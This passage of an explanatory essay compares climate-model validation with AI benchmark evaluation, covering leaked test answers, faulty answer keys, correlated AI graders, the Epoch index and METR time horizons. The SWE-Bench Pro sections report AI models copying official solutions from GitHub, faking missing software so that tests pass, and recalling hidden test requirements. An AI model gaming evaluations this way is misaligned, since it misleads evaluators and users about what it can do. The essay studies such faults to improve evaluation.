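Other failures affect people more directly. Slides published by the Becker Friedman Institute (2026) report that western European heat waves have warmed 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the global average, an increase that models do not capture. *A Land-Sea Contrast Pattern in Surface Temperature and Atmospheric Circulation Trends* (2026) suggests that such regional errors arise partly because models underestimate how much faster the land warms than the sea. This cannot fully explain the errors in the Pacific, because *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature* (2026) examined a model that warms the land slightly too fast, and its ten runs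 still generally failed to reproduce the ocean's trends.

Antarctic sea ice grew for about 35 years, although models predicted it would shrink, and then fell to record lows. Some researchers took the recent loss as a sign that the models had been right. Roach and Polvani (2026) checked this claim against many simulations and disagreed.

Some discrepancies between models and observations have come from errors in the data. One study found that the coldest days in the northern middle latitudes were getting colder, contrary to the models. Later researchers noticed that weather stations had closed in the warmer part of the region, which made the average look colder. Once they corrected for this, the observations showed a slight warming, as the models did. Simpson and colleagues add that a discrepancy is easier to publish than a success, and that researchers who test enough regions and variables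 will find some mismatches by chance.

Tiffany Shaw of the University of Chicago and Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology nevertheless think the regional surprises may force climate scientists to rethink their standard approach. They suspect that current models miss some ways small-scale processes, such as those in tropical storms, affect the large-scale circulation. The institute's summary of their argument, *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, stresses that it does not weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the global response rests on well-understood physics.

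### When does agreement count as evidence?

The Pacific also shows that agreement among simulations can be weak evidence of their accuracy. Almost all of them erred in the same direction, but if their errors had been independent, some should have erred in the other.

Climate models share errors because modelling centres borrow code from one another, reuse their own older versions and often use the same simplified formulas for clouds. Simpson and colleagues advise researchers not to let related models dominate a comparison, and mention weighting as one remedy. The problem already existed in the early 1970s, when most simple models took their climate sensitivity from a few more complex ones, so any agreement between them on the warming came partly from using the same estimates.

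The odds calculation used earlier for aquifers and blind tests shows how much independence between models matters. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of projecting drying for a region that will become drier, and a 30% chance of projecting it for one that won't. One projection of drying then multiplies the odds of drying by 3. Five independent models that all project drying multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. But if all five use the same cloud formula and that formula determines the result, together they multiply the odds by only 3.

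In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that if models with different simplifications all give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any of the simplifications. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Wendy Parker later asked whether this reasoning holds for groups of climate models, and concluded that agreement alone does not show that a projection is likely to be true. Someone also has to show either that the group probably includes an accurate model or that the models would probably have disagreed if the projection were false.

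Agreement among models is still some evidence that they are right. Models that treat clouds and oceans very differently all predict warming when carbon dioxide rises, and so does a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Few shared mistakes could explain that. But if models agree about rainfall in a single river basin, the reason could easily be that they use the same formula for storms.

### Adequate for which purpose?

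Parker also proposed asking whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as estimating global warming to within half a degree. She argued that evidence can confirm this adequacy but not the model itself, since every climate model is false in some respects. Adequacy depends on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances, as well as on how closely it matches nature. A model that an expert can use safely may mislead a town council that doesn't know its limits.

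Parker's view resembles Rykiel's idea of validation for a stated use, but it puts more weight on how a test bears on that use. Before treating a good fit to today's temperatures as evidence about future warming, the modeller has to explain why a model inadequate for predicting that warming would probably have fit today's temperatures poorly.

This view makes the mixed record of climate models less puzzling. The 17 old projections support using the models to estimate how global temperature responds to emissions. They give little support for using them to predict how hot a city's heat waves will be in 2060, and in western Europe the evidence counts against that use.

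Someone still has to choose the model's purpose and the acceptable error, an objection Oreskes and her colleagues had raised when others defined validation as compliance with a standard. Suppose a model's estimate of extreme rainfall could be 20% too high or too low. A farmer choosing between two crops might accept that error, but a dam designer might not, because one underestimate could kill people while an overestimate would only waste concrete. The people downstream and the people paying for the concrete may also disagree about how much error is acceptable, and they can't resolve that disagreement with hydrology.

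A model's purpose can have more than one part. Peruzzi (2026) argues in *The evidential role of economic models in legal proceedings* that a model used in court has to inform the judge and also withstand criticism from the other side's experts. In one case he describes, the US Federal Trade Commission tried to block a joint venture between two coal companies. Its expert used an economic model to predict more than $1 billion of harm over ten years. The companies' expert replied that the model ignored the decline of coal. The court declined to choose between the models and relied mainly on a simple index of market concentration.

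Peruzzi considers the index less relevant than the models because it does not measure competition directly. The court still had to reach a verdict, so when it set the models aside, it relied more on weaker evidence. A government that ignores climate models is in the same position, because it must still base its energy policy on some expectation about the climate.

### "Models cannot be verified" as a political argument

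In *Modeling climatic effects of anthropogenic carbon dioxide emissions* (2001), Soon, Baliunas and colleagues concluded from the 1994 paper that scientists should use climate models to test ideas about how the climate works, not to predict the effect of added carbon dioxide.

Critics who reviewed climate models pointed to real faults. Some models of the time needed artificial corrections to their heat flows as large as 100 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide adds only about 4. The critics also acknowledged that their review did not disprove a significant human influence on the climate.

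But their conclusion does not follow from the 1994 argument. Oreskes and her colleagues had said that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, and that includes the hypothesis that carbon dioxide will do little harm. They also accepted that successful predictions can support a model. The IPCC projection published in the same year as the attack was consistent with the warming observed up to 2017, though Hausfather and colleagues warn that such a short period leaves a lot of uncertainty.

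A similar dispute broke out in the United States in July 2025 over a report that the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, had commissioned from five scientists sceptical of mainstream assessments. Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that climate models "offer little guidance" on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, because their sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.7 °C. They added that models generally simulate too much warming and that overly aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. Their summary relied on the models' spread and errors, not on the logic of verification.

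The timing gave the report political weight. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency was proposing to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. In a public comment, the Institute for Energy Research welcomed the report and quoted mainstream climate scientists on the uncertainties of modelling. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Scientific Case for Vacating the EPA's Carbon Dioxide Endangerment Finding* went further, claiming that the climate models used for a national assessment in 2000 gave less guidance than tables of random numbers.

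Many scientists objected to the Energy Department's report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the draft report produced by DOE's Climate Working Group* (2025) called it deeply flawed and "anti-science". The US National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that even stronger evidence now supported it.

Christy and colleagues were right that some models run hot, as Simpson's and Aru's teams also found. But Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the older models systematically overestimated warming. The sceptics also said they chose to focus on topics that recent assessments played down or left out, so their list of failures is not a fair sample of how models perform.

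They were also inconsistent about uncertainty. After finding that climate models offer little guidance, they cited "models and experience" as evidence that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They expected US policy to have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate, which is itself a projection. A range from 1.8 to 5.7 °C does not include zero, and without other evidence, someone who distrusts the models has no more reason to expect the low end than the high end.

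### What uncertainty implies for a decision

If a town estimates a 30% chance of a flood that would do $100 million of damage, its expected loss is $30 million. A town that cares only about the average outcome should build a wall that prevents the damage if it costs $10 million but not if it costs $50 million, even though it is equally uncertain about the flood in both cases.

More uncertainty can strengthen the case for action if damage grows faster than warming. Suppose damage rises with the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3 °C, it does 9 units of damage. An even chance of 2 °C or 4 °C gives the same average warming but 10 units of damage on average. But the cost of cutting emissions is also uncertain and may rise steeply as the cuts get deeper, so the same reasoning can favour a more gradual start.

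Waiting for better evidence makes sense if it will arrive before the damage and the decision can still be changed. Some of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, as Christy and colleagues themselves note, so a government that waits 30 years for a regional trend to become clear cannot undo the emissions of those years. A government that spends heavily now on a sea wall in the wrong place can't recover the money either.

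## When is an AI evaluation consistent but ungrounded?

Climate scientists could check their old projections because thermometers kept recording the temperature independently of the models. People who evaluate AI systems seldom have such a record, and can usually compare test scores only with scores from other tests.

A test score is an observation, like the water level in a well. The conclusion someone draws from the score is the part of an AI evaluation that resembles a numerical model. An evaluator needs auxiliary assumptions to infer a skill from test scores, just as a modeller does to infer an aquifer's recharge from water levels. Both may settle on a wrong explanation that fits everything they have measured.

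### What a coding score takes for granted

SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had recommended, turned out to have many faults. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them, leaving 642 in the new version.

The AI system can't see the tests that decide whether its code works. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving all but four tasks. Anyone who concludes that it could do almost any similar task for a company is also making the assumptions in this table.

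| Assumption | What the benchmark does | Why the assumption may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the work | Draws tasks from 11 open-source projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript | Companies also have old, private code in other languages |
| The prompts and tools suit the system | Runs each AI model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and carries out its commands | The AI model Inkling scored anywhere from 84.1% to 91.6%, depending on the scaffold |
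| The system had enough time | Allows 50 minutes a task | Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, though it still passed 65 of them |
| The scoring is right | Lets hidden tests decide | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| The system worked out the answers | Blocks the internet during the test | The official solutions were public before developers trained the AI models, which may remember them |
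| The test resembles real use | Supplies a written specification | Engineers often have to find out what the customer wants, and a system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested |

Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but the result for one system may not hold for another. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored within two percentage points of their best in all three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tried. Someone who had tested only those two would have concluded that scaffolds hardly matter, but the choice of scaffold did matter for Inkling.

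The choice of tools has made a much bigger difference elsewhere. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it could use Python. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, got only 11% with its own setup.

### Same score, different skill

Suppose an AI system has the skill to solve a share $s$ of the tasks in a test, and would pass a share $f$ for some other reason whether or not it had the skill. If those other passes fall equally on tasks it can and can't solve, its score is

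$$\text{score} = s + (1 - s)\,f$$

Very different systems can then get the same result.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it has the skill to solve | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Tasks it would pass for another reason | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a company uses System C because of its score, the system will fail four jobs out of five. Rerunning the test won't reveal the problem, because all three systems will score about 80% again. This is the same non-uniqueness as in the two aquifers, with $s$ and $f$ in place of recharge and transmissivity.

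The other reason could be that the answers leaked into the training data, that the tasks allow a shortcut, or that the scorer accepts bad work. An evaluator needs a different check for each. System C will score lower on freshly written tasks if it has memorised the answers, but it will still score 80% on them if its score comes from a lenient scorer.

### Reciting the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to detect when an AI model has memorised a test. The researchers gave each of four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered.

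Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions. In one problem it copied the misspelling "examble".

Of the four AI models, ERNIE had the highest average across 20 benchmarks, at 85.17. When the researchers gave no credit for any question a model had recited, ERNIE's average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. The other three averages fell by 1.3 to 5.0 points.

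The lower figure doesn't measure ERNIE's true ability either. It assumes that ERNIE couldn't have solved any of the recited questions without memorizing them, which surely underestimates it. But the researchers counted only complete matches, so they may have missed questions that ERNIE remembers less exactly. They showed that the original score can't be trusted, but not what the right score would be.

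Leaks distort scores most on hard tasks. After *BenchChecker* (2026) removed leaked tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, the top ten entries' success rates fell by more than 20% on one-to-four-hour fixes and by less than 10% on quicker ones. The formula above gives the same pattern, because leaked answers add $(1 - s)f$ to the score, which is largest when the system has little skill.

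Developers can also leak test material into the later stages of training. To check for this, researchers made small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks, and the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. But the changed tasks may be harder. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, warn that the conclusions of such checks can result from details of the set-up that readers never see. They ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two AI models, and none of the results met their standard for confirmation.

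A task that asks for four-part choral music provides more specific evidence. The instructions don't limit how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests check for such limits. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges from the hidden tests. Music textbooks contain standard ranges, so a single match could be a good guess. But Kimi K3.1 Pro listed apparent hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor did so on only 6.

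### Copying the solution

A system can also find the answer during the test. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading AI model had solved 351 of the tasks by copying the official solutions from GitHub, the website where the projects keep their code. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

AI systems don't always pass the same tasks, so some of the 114 lost passes may be due to chance. Another team, independently repairing the same benchmark, blocked similar leaks and saw 186 of one AI model's passes turn into failures, while only 15 results changed the other way. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers should have been closer. The 237 surviving results also show that an AI model may copy an answer it could have worked out, so copying doesn't prove that it lacks the skill.

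Even with the internet blocked, some systems that couldn't download a piece of software made a fake version of it, and their code passed when tested on the same machine. The original set-up would have given full marks to a system that wrote no code but replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now copy each solution to a clean machine before grading it.

### Faulty answer keys

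Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, including 43% of those in the three easier tiers. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. If the old version marked correct answers to every faulty problem wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57% on those three tiers, and an AI system that scored 40% would have solved about 70% of the sound problems.

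Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Part of any rise in scores between the two versions comes from the corrected answers, because an unchanged AI system could score higher on the new version.

Scoring errors can raise or lower a result. Of the 480 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed, 403 had faults that could make correct code fail, such as tests for a requirement that the instructions never mentioned. Another 56 had faults that made the task too easy or let incorrect code pass. In 34 of those, the tests were too weak, including one case where they accepted a storage function that stored nothing. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in the Nebraska groundwater model, so a plausible total doesn't show that the scoring works.

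A faulty answer key can also reveal a leak. If a student gives the same wrong answer as a misprinted exam key, the student has probably seen the key. OpenAI found similar evidence when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later version of the software in its written reasoning.

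Dan's team checked each repair by asking a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, to write the code from the new instructions alone. They kept the repair only if that code passed the hidden tests. This is a good check on the scoring, and it makes SWE-Bench Pro V2 a sounder test. The benchmark is still ungrounded as a measure of software engineering, because none of the repairs involved comparing the scores with how well the same systems perform for the people who use them.

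### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what their benchmark measured, but the review's experts found that the meaning was contested for almost half of those definitions.

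Just over half of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, including a suggestion by a benchmark's makers that their design captured users' intentions better. The review covers only academic conference papers up to 2024, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks agree with one another. They set aside eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't use. If the benchmarks' labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark than with another reasoning benchmark.

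Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed across the two categories as closely as within them. But safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. Some of them may be poor tests, but Desai and colleagues point out that a label like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated tendencies.

They also found individual benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the AI model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure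 of bias that developers report when they release a new model.

Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or an AI grader, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because they have the same format.

Designers can build benchmarks that separate different tendencies. Some tests measure whether an AI model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, as one would expect if some are simply more cautious than others.

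### One number from 59 benchmarks

Since many benchmarks rank AI models in a similar order, Epoch AI combines them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the AI model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong AI models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of about 145, so an AI model with capability 140 should score about 25% and one with capability 150 should score 72%.

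The method estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. It can compare two AI models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests, because their scores indicate which test is harder. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks as inputs and reports results for 264 AI models. Combining so many benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad one. But the combined calculation uses only benchmark scores, so it can't detect a fault that most of the benchmarks share. Its inputs include developer-reported scores for GSM8K and OpenBookQA, and ERNIE's base model recited at least 80% of each benchmark.

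Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between rankings, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old AI models with new ones. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet also know more words, because older children have both. Among ten-year-olds, the link almost disappears. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own figures, since AI models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

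### Twenty tests that count as two

How much twenty tests tell us depends on whether they make the same errors. If a set of $n$ measurements have errors of the same size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the set carries as much information as this number of independent measurements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965). It follows because averaging $n$ measurements divides the variance by $n$ if their errors are independent, but if the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance is $1 + (n - 1)\rho$ times as large as it would be with independent errors.

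For twenty tests whose errors correlate at 0.5, the formula gives an effective number of 20/10.5, or about two. If each test has a typical error of 10 points, averaging twenty independent tests would cut the error to 2.2 points, but averaging these twenty cuts it only to 7.2. Adding more tests of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 2.

Many benchmarks use an AI model to mark answers, and some use a panel in case one grader makes a mistake, but the graders can make the same mistakes. Kohli gave nine graders from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51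 pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

People had disagreed a lot about a third of Kohli's pairs, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But other studies that used different material also found shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 graders that labelled products for online shops provided about as much information as 2.6 independent graders.

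Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading AI models from three companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together are worth about 1.4 independent graders. In up to 28% of comparisons with a different panel, treating every vote as independent would have produced a significant difference that disappeared under a proper test.

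It isn't clear how much it helps to choose graders from different companies. Doing so made almost no difference for the leading AI models in that study, but in *SynthAVE*, graders from the same family shared more errors than graders from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models share more errors if they have the same developer, and also if they are more accurate.

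Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number doesn't measure accuracy. When they added five weaker graders to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right more often than a majority vote of all eleven graders.

### A general ability or a shared fault?

The formula needs the correlation between errors, so Epoch AI's 0.73, which is the correlation between scores, should not go into it. Two bathroom scales can agree because they share a fault or because both work. Benchmarks may likewise agree because some AI models really are better at most things. Kohli could tell errors from correct answers because people had already judged the sentences, but nobody has an independent measure of an AI model's ability.

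Agreement among benchmarks can't by itself show how much they measure real ability. Suppose twenty benchmarks each have scores with a variance of 4 across a group of AI models. Real ability might account for 3 of those 4 units, and each benchmark's own quirks for the other 1. Or ability might account for only 1, a fault shared by all the benchmarks (such as leaked answers) for 2, and quirks for 1. Any two of the benchmarks would correlate at 0.75 in both cases.

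A new test without the shared fault would distinguish the two cases. Its results should correlate with the average of the twenty old ones at about 0.86 if ability explains most of the agreement, but at only about 0.40 if the shared fault does. To make such a test, evaluators would have to write the tasks after the AI models' training had ended, keep them private and use a different format and scorer. They should also compare AI models released at about the same time, or the newer ones will score higher on both the old tests and the new one.

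Even if the scores are accurate, there may be no single ability behind them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one common factor accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores, and offers two possible explanations. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, developers work separately on coding, mathematics and other skills their customers want, so all the scores rise together.

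A little evidence supports the contingent explanation. The same analysis found a weaker second factor, which mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did well on tasks that require operating software and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the gap in mathematics had nearly closed for two recent versions by May 2026. Separate work on mathematics or a general improvement could explain that change.

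Statistical studies of the scores don't agree on the number of abilities either. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one study that found three factors and another that found one, and attributes the conflict partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities.

Epoch AI suggests testing AI models on an unusual task that no developer has trained them for. If there is one general ability, the models that lead on other benchmarks should lead on this task too. If developers have raised each score separately, those models may do no better than the rest. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual.

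Whether AI systems have a general ability matters to anyone who wants to use one for work that no benchmark covers. Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI system to find mistakes in its clients' books. If there is a general ability, the firm has good reason to pick the system with the highest index. Otherwise, the index may be of very little use. Field studies of AI at work can help. The firm can also test the candidate systems on last year's books, which have never been public and whose mistakes its accountants have already found.

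## Do capability scores predict what AI systems do in real work?

The nearest equivalent of a post-audit in AI evaluation is a field study, in which researchers record what happens when people give AI systems real work. They can compare the results with what they would expect from the test scores.

The score that people most often apply to real work is the time horizon, from the non-profit research organisation METR. Journalists have likened METR's chart of rising time horizons to Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that the chart helped campaigners who wanted to slow AI development.

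### How METR turns test results into hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) wanted to express an AI system's ability in a unit that people understand. They defined a system's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times people on a suite of tasks. The suite has had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. About four skilled professionals attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

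Next, METR runs the AI system on each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Last, it fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the system's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$. A more capable system has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles.

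Suppose an AI system tries ten tasks of each length once.

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The fitted curve crosses 50% success at one hour, so that is the system's time horizon. It crosses 80% at about 16 minutes. An employer who needs a task done properly four times out of five should use the 16-minute figure.

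Suppose a stronger system solves 49 of the 50 tasks, and its success falls off with task length at the same rate. Its fitted time horizon is about 62 hours, although the longest task takes a person only four hours. If the system fails one more task, the horizon drops to about 31 hours.

METR (2026) acknowledged that its test suite still contained relatively few tasks that the newest AI systems failed, even though it had raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

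### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Near the horizon, a system's chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives a system the same kind of task every week may therefore see it succeed nearly always or nearly never, and can't tell from the horizon which to expect.

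The people METR timed were new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that someone who already knows the project would often be faster. A system with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Leaving out failed attempts creates an error in the other direction. If two engineers finish a task in two hours and two others give up, METR records two hours, though the typical engineer would need longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as engineers typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

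The growth rate is more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number cancels out when systems are compared. The error would not cancel if METR had timed better engineers on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it had.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether difficulty rises evenly with the time a task takes humans. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, estimating this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better than the standard one did. They did not dispute that the horizons have grown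 exponentially.

### Extending the line

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and about two hours for o3. The seven months in the title is METR's original estimate of the doubling time.

METR published a new version in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on tasks relevant to AI research, some of them far longer than any in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

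Anyone who extends this line into the future assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it at the same pace. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the exponential trend is a pattern in the results, and no theory underlies it. Even the Bruun rule, a simple formula that people apply far too widely, was derived from a physical principle, the conservation of sand.

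A few forecasts are old enough to check. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure for any AI system by the end of the year. The best system then had a horizon of about five hours, which would grow in a year to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 50 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Cotra leaned towards the slower trend and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range, before the year was over. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so that result is not directly comparable with the forecast.

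Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written in early 2026, predicted that progress would slow that year or the next, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The November figures show no slowdown yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year.

Past time horizons have predicted later ones fairly well, though Cotra's forecast was too low. Time horizons are test scores, however, so this doesn't show that they predict what AI systems do in real work.

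### METR and its critics

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, questions whether the time people need to complete a task is a sensible measure of its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard as Shannon's.

The essay's more practical objection is that benchmarks may consist mostly of the tasks that AI systems are best at. A test designer needs to know in advance what counts as a solution, and for many important problems nobody does. Developers can also train an AI system on anything that a program can score. The essay compares predicting transformative AI from such tasks to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

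One reader commented below the essay that the trend needs no theory, since people also rely on other regularities in AI that nobody can derive from first principles. An author of METR's paper objected to how the essay described the paper's checks, which included comparing tidy tasks with messier ones. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

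That is a good defence of the growth rate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a system can do a particular job today, because a horizon measured on software tasks could be a hundred times too long or too short for accounting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting the chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that reading. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and the AI systems it tested did worse on messier tasks.

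### Are developers faster with AI?

METR also tested AI systems directly on real work in a 2025 randomised controlled trial with experienced open-source developers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the developers took 19% longer when they used the AI systems of early 2025.

Someone who looked only at coding scores would probably have expected the opposite. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the time horizon compares an AI system with a newcomer, while these developers were experienced.

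That result is now out of date. METR repeated the study with newer AI systems, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these systems make developers materially faster. But METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI.

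Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 50% for five of them and by 10% for the other five. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Many developers also now run several AI agents at once. If three agents each finish a task in an hour, the developer gets three tasks done in that hour, but a study that times each task separately records an hour for each.

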